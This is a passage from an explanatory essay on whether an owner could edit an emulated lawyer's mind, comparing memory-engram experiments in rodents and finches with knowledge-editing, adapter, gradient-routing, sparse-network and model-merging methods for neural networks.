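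Mice with this protein in their motor cortex learned to stay on a rotating rod. Hoshiba and colleagues report that the training remodelled 14.7 per cent of spines in about 16 per cent of neurons in the upper layers, and 5 per cent of spines in about 23 per cent of neurons in a deeper layer. Each affected neuron had about 100 tagged spines, according to the UNC School of Medicine. When the team shone blue light on the motor cortex, the mice lost much of what they had learned. Trained mice that had only a fluorescent marker kept their skill under the same light.

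The team also tagged and shrank spines that had grown in the same part of the cortex while mice learned a different movement. This did not affect their skill on the rod, so the damage depends on which spines shrink. An owner would want a slightly different test, erasing one skill and checking that another survives. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* says the experiment also showed that another skill survives, but Hoshiba and colleagues, who include the experiment's lead author, describe only the first comparison.

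When mice learned the rod and then a balance beam, more than half of the spines that strengthened during beam training had not strengthened during rod training. When the mice relearned the rod after the light had erased the skill, many of the same spines grew again. The two tasks overlapped more in cells than in synapses, so an editor who can change single connections might be able to separate two skills or responses that share many cells, like the fly model's responses to sugar and water.

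The tag doesn't last long. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the skill when applied immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. The experimenters think that by then the protein marked spines that had grown spontaneously. This method therefore couldn't remove something an animal learned a year ago.

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, switched a memory in rats off and on again. Before each foot shock, they used light instead of a tone to activate the nerve fibres that carry sound to the amygdala, a region needed for learned fear. After ten pairings, the light alone frightened the rats, which pressed a lever for rewards less often while it was on.

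LTD and LTP in the title stand for long-term depression and long-term potentiation, the lasting weakening and strengthening of synapses, which depend on how fast the incoming fibres fire. The team used 900 light pulses at one per second to weaken the synapses, and five bursts of 100 pulses at 100 per second to strengthen them. Twelve rats received the weakening and then the strengthening treatment, twice over, with a test one day after each treatment. On average, the fear disappeared after each weakening and returned after each strengthening. The changes in the synapses may have been fairly small. In ten anaesthetised rats, the slow pulses reduced the response in the amygdala to 82 per cent of its earlier size, and the fast bursts raised it to 118 per cent.

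Strengthening the synapses alone did not create a fear. In two other groups, of four and five rats, the fast bursts had no effect on behaviour until the rats had experienced the light and shock together. So the bursts restored something the rats had already learned, part of which must have survived the weakening. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that the fear may depend on strengthening a particular subset of inputs, and that learning probably makes other changes too.

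Hoshiba and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Ryan and others. After a shock, mice received a drug that blocked the lasting strengthening of synapses, and they seemed to have forgotten the shock. But shining light on the cells tagged during the shock brought the fear back. An owner who wanted the lawyer to forget a client's secret would have to worry that somebody could revive the memory even if the lawyer couldn't recall it.

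Her behaviour might not settle the question, either, because two rats can be equally calm while their brains are in different states. Rats can lose a learned fear through the slow pulses, or by meeting the tone or light many times without a shock. Nabavi's team found that the fast bursts brought back a fear removed by the slow pulses, but not one lost through repeated exposure.

The best evidence that such a change can spare other memories comes from mice. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, experimenters weakened the synapses one day after mice had learned to fear a tone. The mice were much less afraid of the tone for up to 14 days, but they still feared the place where they had been shocked. Both memories came from the same training, so the edit was fairly precise. However, the experimenters knew in advance which fibres carried the tone, and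 nobody knows where the corresponding fibres for a point of patent law would be.

### Writing a fear and the timing of a song

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. The researchers tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while a mouse explored chamber A. The next day they shocked the mouse in chamber B while using light to activate the tagged cells. Afterwards the mouse froze more than usual in chamber A but behaved normally in chamber C, which it had never visited.

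This first test compared eight mice that had channelrhodopsin with six that had only a fluorescent protein. In a second test, all the mice explored both A and C before the shocks, and the team again activated only the cells from A. The 11 mice with channelrhodopsin became afraid of A but not C. Neither the 12 mice with only the fluorescent protein nor the nine that had channelrhodopsin but received no light became afraid of A. When the team tagged the cells from C instead, another group became afraid of C. Eight more mice avoided the side of a two-chamber box where the team had tagged their cells.

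Mice that received light during the shocks were less afraid of chamber B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that received no light. Ramirez and colleagues think the two places competed for the association with the shock, or that the light interfered with how the mice perceived B.

The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. One possible reason is that the sets of cells activated by chambers A and C overlapped by 30 per cent in CA1, but only about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that memories in CA1 depend more on when cells fire than on which cells fire. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, cells tagged throughout the forebrain stayed active for much longer during the shocks. The mice then showed fear only when they were in one of the two places and the cells tagged in the other were active.

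Ramirez's team created a link between two things the mouse's brain could already represent, a chamber and a shock. An owner could perhaps use the same approach to make the lawyer distrust a particular client, but it would not teach her anything about a client she had never met.

In 2019 Wenchan Zhao, Todd Roberts and others wrote new information into the brains of young zebra finches. A young male memorises his father's song, then practises for weeks until he can sing it. TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?*, by Zhao and Roberts, describes how they made the pathway from NIf, an area that handles sound, to HVC, which helps control singing, sensitive to light. They then gave young birds that had never heard an adult's song either long or short light pulses. The long pulses led to abnormally long syllables, and the short ones to abnormally short syllables. The light lessons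 lasted two days according to Optics and Photonics News' *Teaching Birds a Song—with Light*, but five according to the science news site Labroots, which gives pulse lengths of 50 to 300 milliseconds.

*Finding the Engram*, a dissertation that describes experiments of this kind, reports that birds given light during lessons from a live tutor learned only from the light. Destroying cells in the pathway before the lessons prevented birds from learning a tutor's song, but destroying them afterwards made no difference. The memory must therefore end up beyond this pathway, though the experimenters didn't find out where.

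Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to composing a memory, since the experimenters chose the duration. But if a finch could reproduce durations between 50 and 300 milliseconds to the nearest 10, they would have had only 26 options, which is less than five bits of information. Live Science's *Scientists Implant False Memories into Bird Brains* notes that duration alone isn't enough to teach a finch a full song. The light also supplied only a target for the bird's singing, which the bird then had to learn to reach through thousands of attempts. For the lawyer, the equivalent would be a false memory of hearing a good legal argument, after which she would still have to practise making one.

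Another experiment with finches made the brain easier to teach. Adult zebra finches normally no longer add syllables to their song. In *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period*, experimenters played an artificial song to adults 200 times a day for four weeks, and each time used light to silence cells in HVC that inhibit others. The treatment led to new song elements in a comparison of six treated birds with four controls. With so few birds this is tentative, but it suggests a use for local edits that requires much less knowledge than writing a skill directly. If Hanson is right that old minds become inflexible, an owner might restore the lawyer's ability to learn in one region, and the lawyer could then learn the skill through ordinary practice.

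### How widely one memory is spread

*Brain-wide mapping* found that the engram of one frightening experience, a shock, is spread across multiple regions of the mouse brain. The experimenters tested some of these regions by tagging cells during the shock and activating them later in a neutral place.

They had to try several light frequencies, because the right one depends on the region. In the dentate gyrus, 20 pulses a second bring a memory back, while cells in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex respond better to four pulses a second. Ramirez's team used the same light settings in CA1 as in the dentate gyrus, which may help explain why they failed to bring a memory back there. Reactivating a memory therefore requires knowing how its cells must fire as well as which cells they are.

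Learning a motor skill can also change synapses outside the motor cortex. Roth and colleagues watched synapses in mice that were learning to reach with a forelimb. Synapses strengthened in the motor cortex and, if the mice could see during training, in the visual cortex too. Suppressing the visual cortex with light made the mice worse at the task.

This makes erasing much easier than writing. If a skill depends on ten regions, damaging any one of them may be enough to ruin it, even if the other nine are unchanged. That is probably why shrinking spines in the motor cortex alone could ruin a skill. To write the skill, an editor would have to make the right changes in all ten regions, and those changes would have to be compatible.

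Most of this evidence also concerns fear. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, concludes that the main findings about how engrams work in the dentate gyrus come almost exclusively from studies of unpleasant memories. Experimenters favour fear because one shock creates a lasting memory and freezing is easy to measure. A lawyer builds up knowledge over years and uses it to give thousands of different answers, so that knowledge may be organised quite differently.

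### What an emulation would add

The owner of an emulation would not need viruses or light. The software already holds the strength of every synapse, so the owner can save the lawyer's state before and after a period of study and subtract:

Δ = *w*<sub>after</sub> − *w*<sub>before</sub>

Here *w* stands for the strengths of all the synapses. The result is a tag that covers every region and never expires. To remove what the lawyer learned, the owner could try subtracting Δ from her present state.

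The subtraction would also remove everything else that happened to her in the same period, such as a quarrel with a colleague. The owner could reduce this problem by having 100 copies study the same book in different circumstances and averaging their changes. If the incidental changes are independent, averaging shrinks them to about a tenth of their usual size, since they fall with the square root of the number of copies. This works only if the book changes the same synapses in every copy. Identical starting states make that more likely, but copies whose first weeks differ may store the second week differently. If the lawyer has used her patent law for years since, later knowledge may also depend on the synapses the owner wants to reset.

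Shrinking a spine with light is irreversible, as *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes, so the experimenter gets one attempt per mouse. The owner of a saved state can reset some of the synapses in Δ, then undo the change and try others.

How useful this is to the owner depends on how the memory is stored. Hoshiba and colleagues estimate that a human brain has trillions of synapses. If a course of study changed one in 1,000, Δ would have billions of entries. Suppose a fact depended on a single entry out of a billion. The owner could reset half of the entries, see whether the fact disappeared, and repeat the test on the half that contained the entry. About 30 tests would be enough, because 2<sup>30</sup> is slightly more than a billion. But if the fact is spread over 100,000 entries, resetting either half may blur it without removing it, in which case even the first test would not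 narrow the search. The owner would then need some idea of how the entries work together.

An owner with complete access would still not know what any pattern means. Suppose a patent office extends a deadline from 12 months to 18. The owner might find the synapses that changed when the lawyer learned the old deadline, but would not know from this how to alter them so that she believes the new one. Zhao and Roberts could write a duration because the code was simple, with longer pulses giving longer syllables. They also wrote it into a pathway that carries sound information towards the motor system. The owner could work out a similar code for the lawyer's hearing by playing her many known sentences and recording the activity each one produces. Imposing that activity on her would then have the same effect as reading her the sentence aloud, so the owner would still be teaching her in the ordinary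 way.

Deeper in the brain, the surest way to find the right change would be to let a copy read the new rule and see which synapses change. That copy would then already know the rule, so tagging what she learned saves work only if the owner can transfer the change to a mind that has not read it. These experiments used each mouse's own tagged cells, and none tried to move a memory from one mouse to another.

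## Editing facts and skills in artificial neural networks

Engineers can choose a new fact, calculate how a language model's weights would have to change for the model to output it, and make that change. The owner could not do this to the lawyer's memory of the patent deadline. The edit becomes part of the model, unlike a persona vector, which works only while somebody keeps adding it.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

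The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Every layer adds to these numbers in two ways. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block works on each token separately.

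To find out where the model recalls a fact, the team ran it three times on an unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it normally completes with "Seattle":

1. They ran the model normally and recorded its internal activity.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle". The model had lost some of the information about the subject and was likely to get the answer wrong.
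3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded activity at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became more probable again, that activity carried information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise made the right answer 18.6 percentage points less probable, and restoring one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for much more of this recovery than attention did. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

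An experimenter could run a similar test on the emulated lawyer by garbling the name of a patent office as she hears it, then restoring the activity of one group of neurons at a time.

### Rewriting one association

A feed-forward block contains two tables of weights, or matrices. The first produces a list of numbers called a key, *k*, which identifies the subject. The second, *W*, multiplies the key to give a value, *Wk*, which contains what the model recalls about the subject. ROME changes only *W*, so that one key produces a new value *v*:

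*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *Λ*(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*k*)

- *k* is the subject's key, averaged over texts in which the name follows various random openings.
- *v* is the value to be stored. The team finds it by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the block's output until the model gives the desired answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a".
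- *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the desired value and the present one.
- *C* summarises the keys the layer already uses. If those keys are the columns of a matrix *K*, then *C* = *KK*<sup>T</sup>. The team estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

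Many changes to *W* would make the new key produce the new value. The formula gives the one that least alters the values for existing keys, measured by total squared error.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and *W* leaves every key unchanged, so its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a sample of text, the key (1, 0) occurs four times and the key (0, 1) once, so *C* has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The owner wants the key (1, 1) to give the value (3, 1) instead of (1, 1).

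The difference *v* − *Wk* is (2, 0), and *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k* is (0.25, 1). The dot product of (0.25, 1) and the key is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so *Λ* is (2, 0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0). The change to *W* has rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0), so the new *W* has rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1). The new *W* turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required.

However, the common key (1, 0) now gives (1.4, 0), and the rare key (0, 1) gives (1.6, 1), so the rare key's value has changed four times as much as the common key's. Without *C*, each value would have changed by 1, and the total squared error over the sample would have been 5 instead of 3.2. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which makes it much easier to change one key's value without changing others, but keys for similar subjects still overlap.

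Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the models had assigned a low probability. After each of 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one. When the team reworded the prompt, this was so in 96 per cent of cases. For similar subjects that should have kept the true answer, that answer was still more probable 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the false answer more probable every time, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40 per cent. When the team changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

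ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. A model that has learned what the Space Needle is does not automatically name it when asked for Seattle's landmark, so correcting both directions takes two edits.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended the method to many facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Their version, MEMIT, collects the keys of all the new facts in a matrix *K*<sub>1</sub> and the corresponding differences in *R*, and makes one change that fits them together:

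*Δ* = *RK*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>(*C*<sub>0</sub> + *K*<sub>1</sub>*K*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

*C*<sub>0</sub> is *C* multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT spread the changes over six layers. After 10,000 edits, the model gave 96.7 per cent of the new answers, or 89.7 per cent when the questions were reworded, and did almost as well as before on unrelated questions. After 10,000 edits made one at a time with ROME, the model gave 21 per cent of the new answers and got nearly all the unrelated questions wrong.

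### Consequences of an edited fact

If the patent deadline moves from 12 months to 18, the lawyer must also give different advice to a client who filed 14 months ago. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. For example, if a footballer changes teams, the model may also have to update his league and country of residence, but not who his mother is.

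The researchers used thousands of edits and six kinds of question. Some questions tested facts that follow logically from the edit, or from combining it with another fact the model had learned. Others tested whether facts that should stay the same had changed. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method averaged only 38 to 66 per cent across the models. The methods did well when a question just used another name for the same subject. But when ROME edited facts about well-known subjects in GPT-J, the model got only 5.5 per cent of the logical consequences right.

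Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On average it beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA and by more than 10 on a 20-billion-parameter model. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to improve weight editing by using logical rules to pass an edit on to related facts, but this requires having the rules. For the lawyer, the equivalent of the prompt is telling her about the new deadline, which she could then apply to each client's case herself.

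An emulated lawyer would also keep learning after an edit. If she remembered advising clients about a 12-month deadline but now believed it had always been 18 months, she might investigate and correct her other beliefs, or she might go back to believing it was 12. The facts stored in a language model with fixed weights don't change between edits.

### Realistic tests and repeated edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual tests had made editing look far better than it was. Averaged over six methods, editing corrected 38.5 per cent of a Llama 2 model's wrong answers, while earlier work had reported about 96 per cent.

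The usual tests made success easier in four ways. Their questions used exactly the same wording as the edit. At each step of the answer, they gave the model the correct preceding words, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

The team edited Llama 3 with ROME and used a second model to judge its answers. The judge accepted 95 per cent of them when they were cut to the right length, but 48 per cent when the edited model generated text until it stopped on its own. One model, for instance, named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name.

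The next table gives Yang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GRACE and WISE store edits in extra memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Method | Usual test, one edit (%) | Realistic test, one edit (%) | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits (%) | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
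| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

ROME was the best method for a single edit, but 1,000 edits made one after another destroyed the model. GRACE preserved what it wasn't meant to edit, but only because it changed almost nothing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that new edits erase earlier ones and alter untargeted facts, although ROME forgot almost three times as many edited facts as MEMIT. A patent lawyer knows far more than 1,000 facts, so such methods could not build up her knowledge one fact at a time.

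Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, have a possible solution. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, MEMIT and a newer method called AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits in sequence, while MEMIT-style editing still worked when the engineers made 10,000 edits together. The team derived a step that gives the same weights after every new edit as starting again from the original model and making all the edits at once. In ROME's notation, their formula simplifies to

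*W* ← *W* + *λ*(*v* − *Wk*)*k*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>

Here *A* is a running total over the keys of the old facts and of every edit so far, and *λ* sets how much the new facts count. Liu and colleagues prove that the total change to the weights then has a fixed upper limit, regardless of the number of edits. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for AlphaEdit and similar methods. In practice, rounding errors could still accumulate.

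Matching the results of a single large batch may not be enough, though. When Yang's team used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in one batch, the success rate in the realistic test was still below 30 per cent.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes a method that beat its rivals on Llama 3.1 for up to 20 edits in sequence, with a score of 67.3 per cent, but fell to 59.2 per cent at 40. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, say existing methods tie a new fact too closely to the wording of the edit. They try to prevent this by also training the model to prefer good answers, and they repeat old edits to protect them. The measurement of side effects is also in doubt. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that an unedited model scored 0 per cent on half of one dataset by one measure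 and 81.2 per cent by another.

One of the more successful recent methods leaves the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a method that looks up relevant facts, adds them to the question, and makes the old answer less probable as the model replies. The paper reports better results on three benchmarks than existing methods for continual editing. An owner could do much the same by giving the lawyer an up-to-date handbook.

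### Where to make an edit

ROME's inventors used tracing to choose which layer to edit, and on average the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but editing those layers still worked.

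At the layer ROME normally edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers there was almost no correlation. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little with other editing methods, at most 3.2 percentage points, even when the aim was to erase a fact.

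Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same list of numbers, so a strong enough addition in one layer could override what others have added. The team tested only short factual statements in two fairly small models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good map of a mind shows where to change it.

A brain has no single list that every region reads and adds to, so the owner may not be able to edit the lawyer without first finding the fact. Location mattered in the mouse experiments by Hayashi-Takagi's team, where shrinking the spines that had grown during a different movement left the mice's skill on the rotating rod intact.

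To use something like ROME on the lawyer, the owner would need a set of synapses that works roughly like *W*, taking in one pattern of activity and putting out another. The owner could record the incoming pattern by mentioning the patent office in many contexts and averaging the responses, much as Meng's team did for *k*. To find the outgoing pattern, the owner would have to search by imposing different patterns on the lawyer and checking what she says. Nobody knows whether her knowledge of a deadline passes through any one set of synapses.

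### Skills as detachable additions

The facts ROME edits each link a subject to an object, such as a monument to a city. Meng's team did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. A skill such as drafting patent claims has no single subject whose key an editor could look up, and the lawyer must be able to apply it to inventions she has never heard of. Engineers instead add a skill by training the model on examples, and they can keep the result separate from the rest of the model by training an adapter.

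The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Trojan and Gębala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, describe its basic form. The original weights *W* stay frozen, and training changes only two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*. The model then uses

*W* + *αAB*

where *α* is a fixed number that scales the addition. If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns and *B* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The number *r* is the rank. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, *W* has about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 65,536, or one for every 256 in *W*. ROME's edit is also a column multiplied by a row, so an adapter of rank 8 is like eight such changes added together, except that training on examples determines what they are.

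Because *W* never changes, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Engineers can keep one adapter for tax and another for patents, and attach whichever one they need. An adapter's small size limits how much it can change the model, but training it on a narrow task can still affect behaviour well outside that task.

The owner of an emulated lawyer could store the changes from a course in patent law as a kind of adapter, but detaching it later would be less clean than in an artificial network. While the lawyer worked with the adapter, her other synapses would keep adapting to the patent knowledge, so after its removal she might remember cases she no longer understood. This hardly matters for short-lived copies. The owner could attach the changes to a fresh copy each morning and end or retire that copy in the evening, although starting from a saved copy of the trained patent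 lawyer would give the same result more simply. A detachable skill would be more useful if it also worked in a mind that had never studied the subject.

### Generating an adapter from text

Training an adapter still requires examples and time for each skill, so several research groups have trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce adapters directly. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes one such system, Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025. Text-to-LoRA generates LoRA weights for each layer from a description of a task in a single pass.

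*Parametric Skills* (2026), which does the same for software-engineering skills, gives the steps as a formula. A frozen text encoder *g* turns the description *s* into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork *h* turns that list into the adapter:

adapter = *h*(*g*(*s*))

The system reshapes the result into *A* and *B* for each layer and loads them into the model. During training, the model attempts tasks with the generated adapter attached. The system traces the error back through the adapter to the hypernetwork and updates only the hypernetwork. After that, adding a new skill requires no further training.

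Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, both from 2026, turn a whole document into an adapter. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a similar system that reads a text once and then answers questions without the text in the prompt. *vSFT* (2026) points out that people can store and edit such adapters as ordinary text and generate the weights only when needed. The paper also uses a generator to update an agent repeatedly in response to a supervisor's comments.

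A short description, like a global setting, holds too little information to contain a skill, so the rest of the skill must come from the model or from what the hypernetwork learned in training. A document can supply new information, but generated adapters seem to differ from trained ones. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that ordinary training on different documents produces adapters with almost nothing in common, while generated adapters resemble one another much more. This may be because a generated adapter consists partly of a general instruction to answer from a stored document.

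A generator for emulated minds could make editing worthwhile in rare jobs, because it would be a general method. It would also get around the black-box assumption, because the generator would learn how the mind stores a skill, so no person would have to. The owner might produce the training data by having copies of the generalist each study a different text for a week and recording how their synapses changed. With 100,000 texts, this would take about 1,900 subjective years, or 17 hours of real time if 1,000 copies ran at once at 1,000 times human speed.

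A generator might not learn much from this, since each record would also include everything else that happened to the copy that week. Hypernetworks for language models learn from how an adapter changes the model's answers, which requires tracing errors back through the whole model. For an emulation, that would mean calculating gradients through a working brain. Even if the generator did learn from the generalist's copies, it might work only for minds that started from the same saved state.

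### Networks trained to be separable

Another way to make editing easier is to decide in advance where a skill will go. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which confines what a network learns about a chosen subject to weights that the engineers have set aside. In simplified form, it adds one factor to the usual training step:

*w* ← *w* − *ηm* ∂*L*/∂*w*

For a text about biology, *m* is 1 for the weights reserved for biology and 0 for the others, so only the reserved weights learn from it. After training, the engineers can delete those weights to remove what the network learned about biology. They need to know which texts are about biology, but not what the weights do.

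*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this method on a model trained on Wikipedia. With the 2024 version, the fully trained model was only about as good as a model trained on partly filtered text had been a fifth of the way through training. A newer variant, SGTM, removed knowledge of biology while damaging other knowledge less than the earlier versions did.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, the training step leaves the first adapter unchanged and changes the second by twice the usual amount, which keeps the overall pressure to learn the same. Engineers can then detach the second adapter.

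Networks can also be trained so that people can understand their connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models in which training forces most weights to be zero. The parts of these models that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Those parts could do the task alone, and disabling them while leaving the rest intact severely impaired performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, which was not true of ordinary models.

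Sparse connections alone do not make a network readable. In the fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues, neurons have about 400 synapses on average, so each contacts well under 1 per cent of the others, yet the responses to sugar and water share 250 neurons. The sparse language models learned their tasks under a strict limit on the number of connections, which presumably favours compact solutions.

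A scanned brain has neither advantage, because it learned before anyone could control where its knowledge was stored. The lawyer learned to read, studied law and picked up the habits of her profession over decades, and no one set aside particular synapses for what she knows about contracts. Starting again with an emulated child would make that control possible, but Hanson expects that early technology won't be able to build a baby's brain.

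The owner could still try to control where the lawyer's brain stores what she learns from now on. While she studied patents, the owner might block lasting changes everywhere except in a chosen set of synapses, or in neurons added for the purpose. Her knowledge of patent law would then be in a known place, and the owner could delete it without touching anything older. But this would also delete whatever else she remembered from those years, unless the owner had lifted the restriction whenever she stopped studying. It is also unknown whether a brain could learn a profession with most of its synapses frozen. In the finch experiments, the memory of a song ended up beyond the pathway it had arrived through, so a brain may need to move what it learns.

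In one technique, OpenAI's researchers train a sparse model alongside a finished ordinary one and connect the two with "bridges", which translate one model's activity into the other's. The training requires that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. A similar sparse model of the lawyer's brain might show which parts of it do what. It would have to replace parts of her working brain well enough that she could keep thinking, and nobody has attempted that even for a fly.

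## Merging copies that have learned different things

Suppose one copy of the lawyer has spent five years on patents and another has spent five years on tax, and the owner wants a single lawyer who knows both. Hanson argues that this could be hard in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to Shulman's paper on groups of copies. Shulman had suggested keeping a group loyal by copying all its members from one central emulation and running each only briefly. Hanson objected that this could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be "no easy way to merge their minds into a single common mind" with all the adaptations. The owner would then have to use one copy for every job, and the copy with the best average may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist.

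Hanson expects owners to avoid the problem by not merging. He thinks it will be efficient to train one emulation intensively and use copies of it for all the work in some range of tasks. The width of that range would depend partly on how well one mind can hold several specialisms. Nobody can test this on emulations, but engineers have been trying to combine specialised artificial networks for years.

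### Why averaging two networks can ruin both

The simplest way to merge two networks of the same design is to average each pair of corresponding weights. A network with only two hidden units shows how this can go wrong. Each unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

If *x* is 3, this is 3 − 0 = 3, and if *x* is −3, it is 0 − 3 = −3. The output always equals *x*. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes nothing about what the network computes. But it does change which weights an engineer would average:

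| Network | Unit 1 (incoming, outgoing) | Unit 2 (incoming, outgoing) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | *x* |
| Units swapped | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | *x* |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks do the task perfectly, but their average outputs zero for every input. Even a network a quarter of the way from the first to the second outputs only *x*/4.

Large networks have the same problem on a huge scale. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a fairly small network with three layers of 512 units has about 10<sup>3498</sup> equivalent orderings, far more than the roughly 10<sup>82</sup> atoms in the observable universe. There is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to end up with the same ordering.

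Ainsworth and colleagues measure the damage as a loss barrier. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of weights and *L* is the error, the barrier is

max over *λ* of *L*((1 − *λ*)*A* + *λB*) − ½(*L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*))

where *λ* runs from 0 to 1. Networks with no barrier between them are "linearly mode connected", which means that an engineer can move in a straight line from one to the other without the error rising above that of the originals.

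To remove the barrier, the team reordered the units of one network to match the other before averaging. One of their methods shows both networks the same data and pairs the units that respond most alike. Another compares the weights directly and takes seconds. The barrier disappeared for networks that recognise handwritten digits. It also disappeared for networks trained on small colour photographs, but only when the layers were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, matching reduced it by 67 per cent. The team also constructed a pair of networks for which no reordering removes the barrier, though ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such pairs.

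In another test, they trained two networks on 100 kinds of picture, one mostly on the first 50 kinds and the other mostly on the rest. After matching, the merged network had a lower error on all 100 kinds than either original, because its probabilities were better calibrated, but it didn't classify more pictures correctly. It also did worse than a network trained on all the data. Merging more than two networks is harder, because the average that each one has to match may itself be a bad network. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) therefore proposes merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

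### Adding what each copy has learned

Networks fine-tuned from the same ancestor usually don't need matching, because their units begin with the same roles in the same places and moderate further training mostly leaves them there. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) cites several experiments in which averages of networks stayed accurate as long as the networks shared part of their training. But Ainsworth and colleagues cite a case in which networks fine-tuned from a common ancestor still had a barrier between them.

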